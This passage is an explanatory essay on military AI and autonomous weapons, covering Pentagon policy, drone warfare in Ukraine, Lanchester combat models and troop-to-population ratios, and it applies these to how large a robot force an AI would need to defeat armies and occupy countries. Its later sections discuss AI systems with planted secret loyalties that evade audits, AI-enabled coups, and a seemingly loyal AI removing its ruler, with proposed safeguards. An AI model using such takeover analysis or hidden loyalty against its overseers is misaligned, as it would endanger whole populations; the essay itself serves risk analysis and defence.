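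The rules may soon loosen. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Gallego warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might deliberately trigger such incidents. Outsiders will find it hard to judge the effect of any change, because the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

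Some senators want to put parts of the directive into the next annual defence act, including testing rules and a duty to report incidents to Congress, because a law is harder to change than a directive. Their bill requires human judgment but does not specify what that would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep lethal force under human authority. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include such limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

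### Replicator, Drone Dominance and a new command

American drone programmes have struggled more with buying drones than with deciding whether to let them fire. The Biden administration started the Replicator initiative in 2023 to give troops several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline, it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, small one-way attack drones that cost about $100,000 each.

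Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key reason. The initiative had no budget of its own, so it had to use the existing contracts of the Army, Navy and Air Force. A committee of the services chose the drones. One office managed the Switchblade's airframe and another managed its warhead. Units that received the drones got no new guidance on how to fight with them.

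Its successor, Drone Dominance, is a competition for more than $1 billion in contracts. The Ukrainian company SkyFall, working with the British firm Skycutter, won the first phase with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the next entrant. Its drone trails a fibre-optic cable, so a pilot can steer it until impact. The Pentagon could buy many drones like this without delegating any decisions to machines.

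The US Army hopes to make and buy millions of drones within two to three years. Steckler thinks the result may be many cheap drones under human control and far fewer large autonomous ones. He considers capable autonomy "likely imminently achievable" for aircraft such as the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet that the American company Anduril designed to fly alongside fighters.

In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone work under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November sets a target for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Such a command needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo says Hegseth can delegate powers he already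 has if Congress does not authorise it in time.

Despite the name, the command's approved mission is mainly to build and sustain uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply. None of the deadlines Vincent reports is for removing operators. One concerns new career fields for robotics, which suggests the Pentagon expects to need more people to run its machines, at least at first.

### Anthropic's refusal

A company that supplies military AI can also set limits on its use, as Anthropic tried to do. Its language model, Claude, was already part of American military systems when the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with coercive measures that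 Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented.

US law does not ban autonomous weapons, so permission for "any lawful use" is broad, but it does not show that the Pentagon had a particular weapon in mind. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) says in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that the Pentagon believes it needs the most capable AI, without guardrails, to stay ahead of competitors.

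The refusal probably had little effect on what the Pentagon could do, because other companies were willing to sell. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without the guardrails Anthropic had demanded, and both faced criticism and resignations, Steckler reports. In 2018, Google said it would not renew its contract for a military AI project called Maven after thousands of its employees objected. But the Pentagon continued Maven without Google, and in 2025 Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons.

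### AI that advises and AI that fires

Maven, now a product of the American company Palantir, is the best-known example of AI that advises. It finds possible targets in images and other data and helps staff process them, but it does not release weapons. This matters for an AI takeover because an AI that only gives advice still needs people to act on it.

Good advice from AI can greatly speed up a war. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, said that computer vision raised the number of targets American forces could process in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran.

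That is about 340 strikes a day, far below the 5,000 targets a day that Maven could process at its top speed. At that speed, it could have processed all 13,000 targets in under three days. The gap suggests that the supply of targets no longer limited the bombing, although processing a target is not the same as attacking it, and staff may process some targets more than once. Aircraft, munitions and the time needed for approval are more likely limits.

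Steckler concludes that Maven greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes without producing strategic success or changing how the United States fights. He compares the campaign to Vietnam, where the number of bombs dropped was a poor measure of progress.

The speed also puts pressure on the people who approve attacks. Five thousand targets a day is one every 17 seconds. If 100 officers each worked an eight-hour shift, they would have almost ten minutes per target. Ten officers would have less than a minute, which is hardly enough to check where the information came from. An army could therefore still require human approval for each attack but cut so many staff that those left couldn't check the targets properly.

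CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of software, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Software that proposes thousands of targets does not count as an autonomous weapon if a person approves each attack, but it may have much more influence over who dies than a drone that chooses which tank to attack.

### What China, Russia and Ukraine say

China's official position on autonomous weapons is less strict than it sounds. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations talks on these weapons, China described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, has no human control at any stage, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and teaches itself to exceed human expectations. If a weapon must meet all five conditions to count as unacceptable, almost none would, since few generals would want to buy one that did. China's armed forces also talk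 of the "intelligentization" of warfare. It is unclear from these statements how much freedom Chinese commanders would give their drones in a real war.

Russia has argued for years that existing law makes a new treaty unnecessary. Its practice in Ukraine fits that position, since it sends drones over Kyiv that nobody can call back, even though it is unclear how well they choose targets.

Ukraine's official position is that a human decides whether to attack, though the alleged test near Chasiv Yar would be an exception. There are practical reasons for the policy too. Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that AI was in use almost everywhere but could make mistakes. Steckler reports that Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots that year and is still recruiting, which suggests it does not expect to replace them within months.

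### The decision in Geneva

Governments met in Geneva in November 2026 at a conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Most wanted to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish within a year. But the conference decides by consensus, so any one country can block a text.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how treaty supporters made concessions one phrase at a time. They began with a binding "protocol", then offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft proposed only to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone.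 Løvold favours a treaty and blames both the United States and Russia, as does JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The countries agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument, but they have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The conference president, Julien Thoni, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons existing humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Clarifying this could still be useful, because armies disagree about what the law already requires. But Russia or the United States can veto the result, and the forum has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). If the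 drafting takes the full two years, the American command could be operating for more than a year before countries agree on a text. Countries that want a ban could negotiate one elsewhere, but the main military powers might not sign it.

### Eight barriers to military AI

Steckler argues that even an eager government would find it hard to change its armed forces quickly. Using autonomous drones as his example, he identifies eight barriers to change in the American military and considers what would happen to those barriers in a total war against an equally strong enemy.

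| Barrier | Example | Likely effect of a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry the sensors and computers that full autonomy needs | More money and talent, though the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with an ageing drone until 2025, although units were leaving the drone behind | Resistance early on, then rapid change |
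| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator had to use the services' existing contracts | Much faster |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | American drones depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | The worst shortages remain |
| Testing and evaluation | The THAAD missile defence system took 16 years from contract to first fielding | Shorter, but with a minimum standard |
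| Integration complexities | A warship captain delayed an AI software update during the 2024 fighting with Yemen's Houthis | Difficult however urgent the need |
| Oversight constraints | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s waited up to an hour for clearance to fire | Faster, but people probably still approve attacks |

He concludes that a total war would reduce most, but not all, of these barriers. The United States built up its industry quickly in the Second World War, but had two years to prepare before joining the fighting. Even then, it rushed the B-29 bomber into production and lost more to engine trouble than to the enemy.

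Seven of the eight barriers would slow almost any new weapon, whether or not a person controls it. Only oversight directly concerns permission to fire, and Steckler describes it as highly flexible and dependent on individual leaders. Pilots in Iraq in the early 2000s reported waiting only about five minutes for clearance. A defence secretary can also change rules of engagement far faster than manufacturers can develop the ability to make magnets. The barriers therefore give more reason to expect a slow build-up of autonomous weapons than to expect armies to keep operators in control of the ones they have.

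Some barriers have also weakened. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. This could speed up fielding, but it could also slow adoption if untested weapons fail and soldiers stop trusting them.

### The pressure to delegate

The opposing case is that war will force armies to delegate the use of force to machines, whatever their leaders prefer. Jamming cuts the link between drone and operator, people react too slowly, and armies run out of soldiers. If one side removes its operators and gains an advantage, the other will have to follow.

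Scharre argues that large swarms would pose a threat that changes faster than people can respond, so defenders would use more autonomy themselves. People would hand over more and more tasks, from analysing intelligence to choosing targets, until they could no longer supervise everything and had to trust the machines, even if no government had decided on full autonomy.

The case for letting machines use force without an operator is most convincing in air defence, where a crew may have only seconds to react. Steckler accepts that full autonomy can save lives there, for example by intercepting a missile aimed at a city. But he notes that the line between attack and defence is blurred. A Ukrainian unit that strikes advancing Russian infantry is defending its position, but is also deciding to kill people.

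Jamming puts the most pressure on armed forces to let drones attack without an operator at long range, where fibre-optic cables don't help. Russia's use of drones over Kyiv suggests that some governments will accept the resulting errors, particularly when most of the victims are foreign civilians.

A shortage of soldiers is a weaker reason to let machines choose targets than it seems, because pilots are only a small part of a drone unit. The shortage matters more if one operator has to direct dozens of drones at once, because they could not check each attack properly.

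Accidents can make armed forces less willing to let machines use force without an operator. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. People were in the loop both times but did not fully understand what the system was doing. Scharre writes that after the second incident the military effectively took the Patriot out of service for the rest of the invasion. The United States could do without it against a much weaker enemy, but a country under attack by thousands of drones might have to keep using a system it distrusted.

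### Forecasts

Published forecasts range from next year to several decades away, partly because they describe different things. Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions in 2027. This is not necessarily a forecast of autonomous weapons, because an AI could lead decisions by advising commanders, as Maven does, while people still approve every attack. McAuliffe does forecast autonomous weapons, and estimates that a battlefield will have hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones within a few years. That would be a tiny share of the millions of drones that Russia and Ukraine make.

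In his AI strategy, Hegseth expects AI to redefine military affairs over the next decade, while Scharre thinks the full change will probably take decades. Both forecasts cover whole armed forces, including how they plan, supply and organise themselves. Steckler finds it hard to foresee commanders losing their authority to approve force in the immediate future. He says this could change in a war much larger and faster than any so far, with most soldiers away from the line of fire.

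This evidence suggests that, by the end of 2028, at least one major army will probably let machines attack routinely without human approval in air defence and in some long-range strikes. Armies are much less likely to do the same by then in places crowded with their own troops, where a mistake would kill the soldiers who have to trust the machines.

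## How large would a robot force have to be?

The size of the force needed to defeat an army depends on what the enemy has. Holding a population is closer to police work, so the size of that force depends mostly on how many people there are and how willing they are to obey. The war in Ukraine is a useful guide to the force needed to defeat an army, but a poor guide to the force needed to hold a population.

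### Numbers against quality

The best-known way to weigh numbers against quality comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who worked it out during the First World War with aerial combat in mind. Suppose that A machines fight B machines. Each machine in the first force destroys *a* enemies an hour, and each machine in the second destroys *b*. Each side then loses machines at a rate that depends on how many enemies are firing at it:

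- dA/dt = −*b*B
- dB/dt = −*a*A

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves *a*A dA = *b*B dB. Integrating both sides gives

*a*A² − *b*B² = constant.

If this quantity starts positive, it stays positive, so only the second force can run out of machines. A side's fighting strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The numbers are squared because doubling a force doubles its fire and halves the share of it that the enemy can destroy in an hour.

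*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), applies this law to robot aircraft. In the example described in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, 300 advanced autonomous jets, each nine times as lethal as an opposing aircraft, meet 950 simpler aircraft. The jets' strength is 300 × 300 × 9 = 810,000 and the simpler aircraft's is 950 × 950 = 902,500, so the simpler aircraft win.

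The simple aircraft win, but they lose about 646 of their own to destroy 300 jets. The difference between the two strengths is 92,500, and its square root, about 304, is the number of simple aircraft left at the end. With equal numbers, the jets would destroy nine enemy aircraft for each jet lost, but when outnumbered three to one they destroy only about two.

The larger force might still be cheaper. China's crewed J-20 fighter costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, 950 robots would cost about as much as 200 J-20s. Robots need no ejection seats or pilot training, and an air force could store them for years like missiles.

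The RAND report's historical example is the German Me 262 of 1945, the first jet fighter to enter service. It was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft, but by Lanchester's law three times as many Mustangs were enough to cancel the advantage. Heitzenrater and colleagues think nine to one is probably about the largest advantage any side can get over a sophisticated opponent. They base this limit on contests between human air forces, and an AI that designed better weapons than any government's might exceed it. But under Lanchester's law the quality a force needs rises with the square of how badly it is outnumbered, so a force facing ten times as many enemies needs machines a hundred times as good.

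### Where the square law fails

The law assumes that every machine can fire at every enemy, knows where the enemies are and switches to a new target as soon as it has destroyed the last one. Real forces seldom fight like this. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) shows that a weaker side can turn a defeat into a clear victory if it can split its enemy into two halves and fight them one after the other. In the RAND example, 300 jets would, under the law, destroy all 950 simpler aircraft and have about 200 jets left if they fought them in two separate groups of 475.

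Hiding has a similar effect. An attacker who can't see individual targets has to fire into an area, and more defenders in that area then mean more hits. Strength then grows in proportion to numbers, not to their square. MacKay argues that the same can happen when a few very good weapons face many simpler ones, because the simpler ones cannot all engage at once. Under this linear law, the 300 jets are worth 2,700 simple aircraft and easily beat 950.

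Analysts have also fitted more flexible versions of the equations to past battles, and the best fit varies enormously between battles. One analysis of a range of battles, cited by MacKay, implies that strength grows with numbers to the power of only 0.7. The estimated size of the force an attacker needs depends heavily on which rule is used.

| Rule | How strength grows with numbers | Simple aircraft needed to match 300 that are nine times as lethal |
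|---|---|---|
| Square law | Numbers squared | 900 |
| Linear law | In proportion to numbers | 2,700 |
| One fit to past battles | Numbers to the power of 0.7 | About 6,900 |

The historical evidence for the square law is mixed. An analysis of the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945 appeared to confirm it, but it describes the tank battle of Kursk badly. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports "catastrophic predictive failures" when conventional models are used to reproduce German losses there. Lanchester meant the law to apply to air combat, but Horwood, MacKay and Price examined several air campaigns in an article for Air Power Review and found that they did not follow it. Numbers worked differently for attackers and defenders, and they argue that theorists who recommend concentrating forces to attack have missed this. The RAND example is best read as an illustration that numbers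 can beat quality, because its exact figures depend on a law that air combat has not followed.

FPV drones fit the equations worst. A drone that destroys itself in its first attack is more like a shell than a gun, and the crew or launcher survives to fight again. For missiles and one-way drones, analysts often use a salvo model instead, in which the defender can stop a fixed number of weapons in each attack. If that number is 100, a raid of 110 drones gets 10 through and a raid of 220 gets 120 through. Doubling the raid multiplies the number that get through by twelve, so a force gains a lot by saving up its drones and launching them together.

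Armed machines would also be only part of the force. In MacKay's simplest model of support troops, where fighting units become more effective in proportion to the support each one gets, an army is strongest with half its units in support. Russia's Rubicon drone detachments are close to that split, with slightly more than half their people in the units that carry out attacks. A robot force without human mechanics and drivers would need machines for the support half too.

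### A rough estimate for defeating an army

Ukraine's drone use gives a cruder estimate that doesn't depend on any law of combat. Ukraine probably builds more than twenty FPV drones for each Russian soldier its drones kill or severely wound. At that rate, a million such casualties would take more than 20 million drones, costing about $10 billion at $500 each. Ukraine and Russia together already seem to make about 15 million FPV drones a year.

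This estimate could be too high or too low. Better guidance would reduce the number of drones needed, perhaps severalfold. However, Ukraine's FPV drones hit more targets because it also uses artillery, mines, reconnaissance drones and infantry, so a force without these would need more drones. Even a million casualties may not defeat a large army that can replace its men, as Russia has so far. The estimate does suggest that the number of drones needed is a weak obstacle to destroying an army, and that the need for people to carry, charge and arm them is a stronger one.

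### Why occupation depends on population

Each soldier that drones kill or wound leaves an army with fewer soldiers able to fight, but in an occupied city somebody has to watch the shops, schools, apartment blocks and roads every day, even when nobody is fighting. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), the RAND analyst Quinlivan therefore measured security forces against the number of inhabitants, not the number of guerrillas. He reasoned that the part of the force that protects people, guards places and cuts off help to the rebels is nearly always larger than the part that seeks out rebels to fight.

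| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|
| UN mission in Cambodia, early 1990s | 2.2 |
| American zone of Germany, after October 1945 | 2.2 |
| Ordinary policing in the United States, 1993 | 2.3 |
| Punjab, India, early 1990s | 5.7 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | About 20 |
| Northern Ireland, for more than 25 years | About 20 |

Planners took their rule of thumb, about 20 per 1,000, from the last two cases, but Quinlivan called the cases "suggestive rather than definitive". The forces that governments used were not always enough to win, and he considered a large force necessary for success but not sufficient.

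The same ratio of personnel to population can also produce very different results. In Germany, which had surrendered, one American constable for every 450 people was enough to keep public order, police the black market and do similar work. The UN had the same ratio in Cambodia, where it had to supervise about 60,000 local police, but it could not coerce or protect anybody by itself.

### The critics of 20 per 1,000

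McGrath, in *Troop Density*, a historical study for the US Army, argues that the figure rests on some questionable assumptions. One problem is whom to count. Malaya's 20 per 1,000 includes soldiers, regular police and special constables, but leaves out a Home Guard of 210,000, not all of them armed or active. Counting the whole Home Guard would raise the ratio to about 58 per 1,000. The American surge in Iraq reached 20 per 1,000 only if the count includes Iraqi forces.

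The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the Pentagon, used 41 counterinsurgency cases to study how force size affects the chance of success. One regression puts that chance at 50% with 16 troops per 1,000 inhabitants and at 75% with 40, twice the rule of thumb of 20. On that estimate, the chance of success rises gradually with force size, with no threshold at 20.

Other researchers think population, the measure Quinlivan used, is the wrong one. The Dupuy Institute, an American research group, analysed 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations and found that outcomes closely followed the number of troops per insurgent. Governments with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won, though many won with fewer. The two measures can give the same answer. In a country of 340 million, 20 troops per 1,000 people is 6.8 million troops. Ten per insurgent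 is also 6.8 million if one person in 500 takes up arms. If one in 100 did, it would be 34 million.

### From one country to the world

The table below applies the historical ratios to a country of 340 million, about the size of the United States, and to a world of 8.2 billion people.

| Personnel per 1,000 | Where the ratio comes from | Country of 340 million | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Occupied Germany | 0.75 million | 18 million |
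| 5.7 | Punjab | 1.9 million | 47 million |
| 20 | Malaya and Northern Ireland | 6.8 million | 164 million |
| 40 | Regression, 75% chance of success | 13.6 million | 328 million |

Ukraine planned to acquire 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026. At that rate, acquiring 6.8 million would take 136 years, though this doesn't account for growth in robot production. Nearly all of Ukraine's current ground robots are for carrying loads and could not search a house. The gap between current supply and the number needed is far larger for ground robots than for drones.

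These figures count people, and one robot would not replace exactly one person. Soldiers need sleep, meals and leave. Quinlivan calculated that an army with a fifth of its units deployed on six-month tours gives each soldier two years between tours, so a human army needs several soldiers at home for each one deployed. A robot needs no leave, and if it could patrol for sixteen hours a day while a police officer works eight, half as many robots as officers might be enough. But robots would also spend time charging and being repaired, and today's machines can do only a small part of a police officer's job. Human collaborators would also reduce the number of robots needed, just as police reduced the need for soldiers in Malaya, where they made up nearly two-thirds of the full-time force.

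An occupier might also start with less than the whole country. Quinlivan thought that an intervening army had to bring the capital under visible control quickly or lose credibility. At 20 personnel per 1,000 residents, a city of 10 million would need 200,000. Holding the capital would give an AI control of ministries, broadcasters and perhaps a port, but most of the power plants, mines and chip factories it depends on are elsewhere.

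### Surveillance, terror and killing

Surveillance is the most plausible way to reduce the number of robots needed. Security forces spend much of their time finding out who is doing what, and AI could watch cameras, read messages and follow payments for a whole population. Patrols would go only where something was happening. If this lowered the required ratio from Malaya's to Punjab's, a country of 340 million would need 1.9 million machines instead of 6.8 million. Robots would still be needed to make arrests and open locked doors, and surveillance becomes less effective when people smash cameras and leave their phones at home.

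The record of human armies gives little support to the idea that terror reduces the number of troops needed because frightened people police themselves. India's campaign against Sikh militants in Punjab involved hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, and it still used about 115,000 people. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* found that armies fighting abroad needed more troops per inhabitant when they relied on coercion than when they tried to win people over. The comparison isn't exact, since an AI's machines would not tire of cruelty or refuse orders, but they too could frighten people into obeying only if those who obeyed were safe.

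Threatening a government takes far fewer machines than threatening each of its citizens. An AI that could destroy a country's cities might make its leaders surrender, and their own police would then keep order. The number of machines needed depends on the weapons and the leaders, and troop ratios don't help estimate it.

The ratios also don't apply if an AI wants to kill people rather than rule them. It would not need patrols or prisons, but it would already have to be self-sufficient, and scattered survivors would be hard to find.

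Between these extremes, weapons that can only destroy are a poor substitute for police. An armed drone can stop a lorry from crossing a bridge, but it cannot look inside the lorry, question the driver or let him go on to the factory with the parts it needs. It can only attack or do nothing. An occupier that wants the electricity grid, the harvest and the workers will soon destroy things it needs if it can respond to disobedience only by attacking, even if it adds millions more FPV drones.

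### How fast defences use up a force

A force also has to replace what it loses. Russia launched more than 1,900 long-range drones, including decoys, at Ukraine in the week of 22–28 November 2026, and Ukraine shot down or jammed almost 1,600 of them, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). Jet-powered drones did better than propeller ones. Of the 1,126 jet-powered drones, 255 were not shot down, compared with roughly 70 of all the others, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026). Ballistic missiles are much harder to stop. Ukraine intercepted 26 from September to November, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

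| Weapon | Share stopped | Launches for every 100 that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller drones and decoys | 91% | About 1,110 |
| Jet-powered drones | 77% | About 440 |
| Ballistic and hypersonic missiles | 8% | About 110 |

These are Ukrainian military figures, and a drone that gets through may still miss. If the defender stops 90% of drones instead of 80%, the attacker has to launch twice as many to get the same number through. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said on 6 December that his forces were shooting down 80% of jet drones, but that the remaining 20% was still "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

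Ukraine stops these attacks with several layers of defence. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* lists airborne and ground-based radars, other sensors, software, fighter aircraft and interceptors. Guns fire cheap ammunition but have a short range and only seconds to hit a fast drone. Cheap nets over roads and trenches stop some FPV drones, but they tear and need constant repair. A laser costs little per shot, but it has to stay on one target long enough to burn through it, and fog and rain weaken the beam.

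Interceptor drones changed the balance most in the spring of 2026. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukraine flew nearly 55% more interceptor sorties in March than in February, and that by May these drones had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. Russian launches then fell noticeably. Russia answered with jet drones that are harder to catch, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine stopped fell. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) reports that by 30 September Ukraine had recovered enough to stop a record 84% of the jet drones.

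The advantage changed hands about every three months, which makes storing robots for years less attractive than the RAND report suggests. The airframe may survive storage, but a drone built to beat the defences used in March would have faced different ones by July. An AI with a secret stockpile would have to keep updating machines it could not test in combat, or win before the defenders adapted.

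Reusable machines are lost more slowly than single-use ones, but the losses add up. If 10,000 bomber drones each fly once a day and 5% fail to return, half are gone within two weeks without replacements, and keeping the force at full strength takes 500 new drones a day. An occupation force would also lose machines to attacks, sabotage, accidents and ordinary wear. If just 1% of 6.8 million ground robots were permanently lost each month, the occupier would need 816,000 replacements a year, about sixteen times Ukraine's planned rate of purchase in early 2026. The first estimate of a force's size therefore covers only the machines it starts with, and its factories and transport have to keep supplying replacements for as long as anybody resists.

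### The defenders' own machines

None of these numbers is fixed, because people would have drones and AI too. Lanchester's law has faults, but it compares two forces, and an AI facing governments that make millions of drones a year would have to match their numbers or fight much better. Defenders would also use AI to hide. Heitzenrater and colleagues describe software that directs swarms of decoys, fakes radio traffic and times troop movements for when no satellite is overhead. They note that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it doesn't have. Hiding favours scattered people over an AI that depends on a few large data centres, which are hard to disguise.

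Governments might not fight together, however, which would reduce the force the AI needs. Suppose that four countries have equal forces and that the AI's machines are exactly as good as theirs. Under the square law, the AI needs more than four times one country's force to beat them all at once, but only a little more than twice that force if it can keep the others neutral while it fights each in turn.

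The defenders' machines also help only while they obey the defenders. If two equal forces have 1,000 drones each and 200 switch from one side to the other, one side has 1,200 and the other 800. By the square law, the larger force is then more than twice as strong as the smaller, without having built any more drones.

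## Could an AI take control of robots that others built?

Defeating a large army might take more than 20 million FPV drones, and occupying a large country might take millions of ground robots. If governments and private customers had already bought these machines, an AI that took them over would need no factories and no secret build-up. Each machine it captured would also leave the defenders with one fewer. Armed forces could put an AI in command of their machines and find out too late that it was disloyal, or an AI outside the armed forces could break into many machines that share the same software.

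### Soldiers who can refuse

A general who wants to seize power needs soldiers, who can refuse to take part. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Robots that fully replaced soldiers would remove this check unless somebody deliberately built in another one.

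Disobedience has also been useful outside coups. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. In September 1983 his computer showed five American nuclear missiles approaching. Petrov ignored procedure and declared a false alarm. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether an automated system would leave room for such a decision.

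The coup argument assumes AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025 and armed forces that have widely deployed fully autonomous robots. Those robots might be openly loyal to one person. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, an army rushes to buy robots because of tension with a rival power. The robots are built to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots could also be secretly loyal to someone. The head of an AI company might have its systems trained to serve him while they appeared to serve the army, and those systems might pass that loyalty on to the military AI they helped design.

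Davidson considers the secret version technically harder. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, he said that a head of state could act openly and claim a legal right to the robots' obedience, whereas a company would have to worry for years about being discovered. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers planted secret loyalties in test models. Outside audits seldom found them, but checks of the training data worked well.

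A plotter might need only part of the army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions. Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that a coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe that all the others already support it. Davidson thinks 10% of an automated army might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. If the 90% fought back, the 10% would lose badly, because by Lanchester's square law they would have only 1/81 of the other side's fighting strength. The outcome would depend heavily on how designers had programmed the loyal machines to handle conflicting orders.

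### From a human coup to an AI takeover

Unlike an AI-enabled coup, which leaves a person in power, an AI takeover takes power even from the person who thought he commanded the machines. Both become easier when armed machines replace the soldiers who might have refused to take part.

Better methods for making AI do what its users want would reduce the risk of an AI takeover but would not prevent a coup, because a would-be dictator also wants AI that obeys him. A coup could turn into an AI takeover. Forethought describes a leader who seizes power with AI that only seems loyal and rules until the AI removes him. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, and the chance of an AI takeover at about the same, but he calls the coup figure "very made up".

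The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that a company able to give an AI a secret loyalty might be afraid to attempt a coup, because it should suspect that the AI had another loyalty the company did not know about. Davidson doubted this, replying that the company might trust its own tests and that companies already deploy AI despite some risk of this kind. He also expects secret loyalty to a person to become feasible before an AI can hide aims of its own, because a large team could deliberately work on creating such loyalty. If so, armed forces will have to guard against human plotters first.

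Both kinds of disloyalty are hard to rule out by inspection. Fujimoto and Benz compare military AI with nuclear weapons. Inspectors could tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical by measuring the neutrons they emitted, but Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable way to verify that an advanced AI model will not make a catastrophic decision.

The variety of military equipment is a better reason for doubt. Davidson expects an automated army to have hundreds of different AI systems running hundreds of kinds of machine, and says it might be very hard for one AI to ensure it could control them all. Contractors and military security staff would also check the designs. This protection would weaken if a single company's AI designed most of the systems in a hurry and reused the same code.

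### Safeguards for an automated army

Forethought's proposals try to replace the soldier's refusal with other obstacles. All of them have weaknesses, some of which the authors acknowledge.

| Safeguard | What it should achieve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Train military AI to refuse illegal orders | Restore the power to say no | The law may be unclear in a crisis, and commanders may not trust a machine to interpret it |
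| Divide command among many officers, or require several to approve large operations | Stop one person from ordering a coup | Slower decisions in war |
| Buy from several suppliers | Limit how many machines one supplier can corrupt | The suppliers may all rely on the same AI company |
| Search models and training data for hidden loyalties | Find a problem before deployment | Auditors may have weaker AI and too little access |
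| Fit a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI | Stop machines that have turned | The signal has to reach them |
| Forbid autonomous weapons to fire on a country's own citizens | Leave insurrections to human soldiers | Unusual cases could defeat the rule |

Dividing command among several officers protects mainly against a human plotter, since machines with their own aims could ignore all of the officers. Using several suppliers helps against both dangers. Davidson suggested in the interview that a robot could run two companies' systems, one controlling it and the other able to shut it down. A coup would then require both systems to be disloyal and to cooperate.

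The off-switch conflicts with one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping autonomous systems within the law, notes that a military system may operate without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. A radio signal cannot stop a drone that is being jammed. Designers could make drones shut down whenever they lose contact, but they would then be useless along much of the Ukrainian front. The switch is more practical for robots stationed near a capital in peacetime, where jamming is rare and a coup would probably begin.

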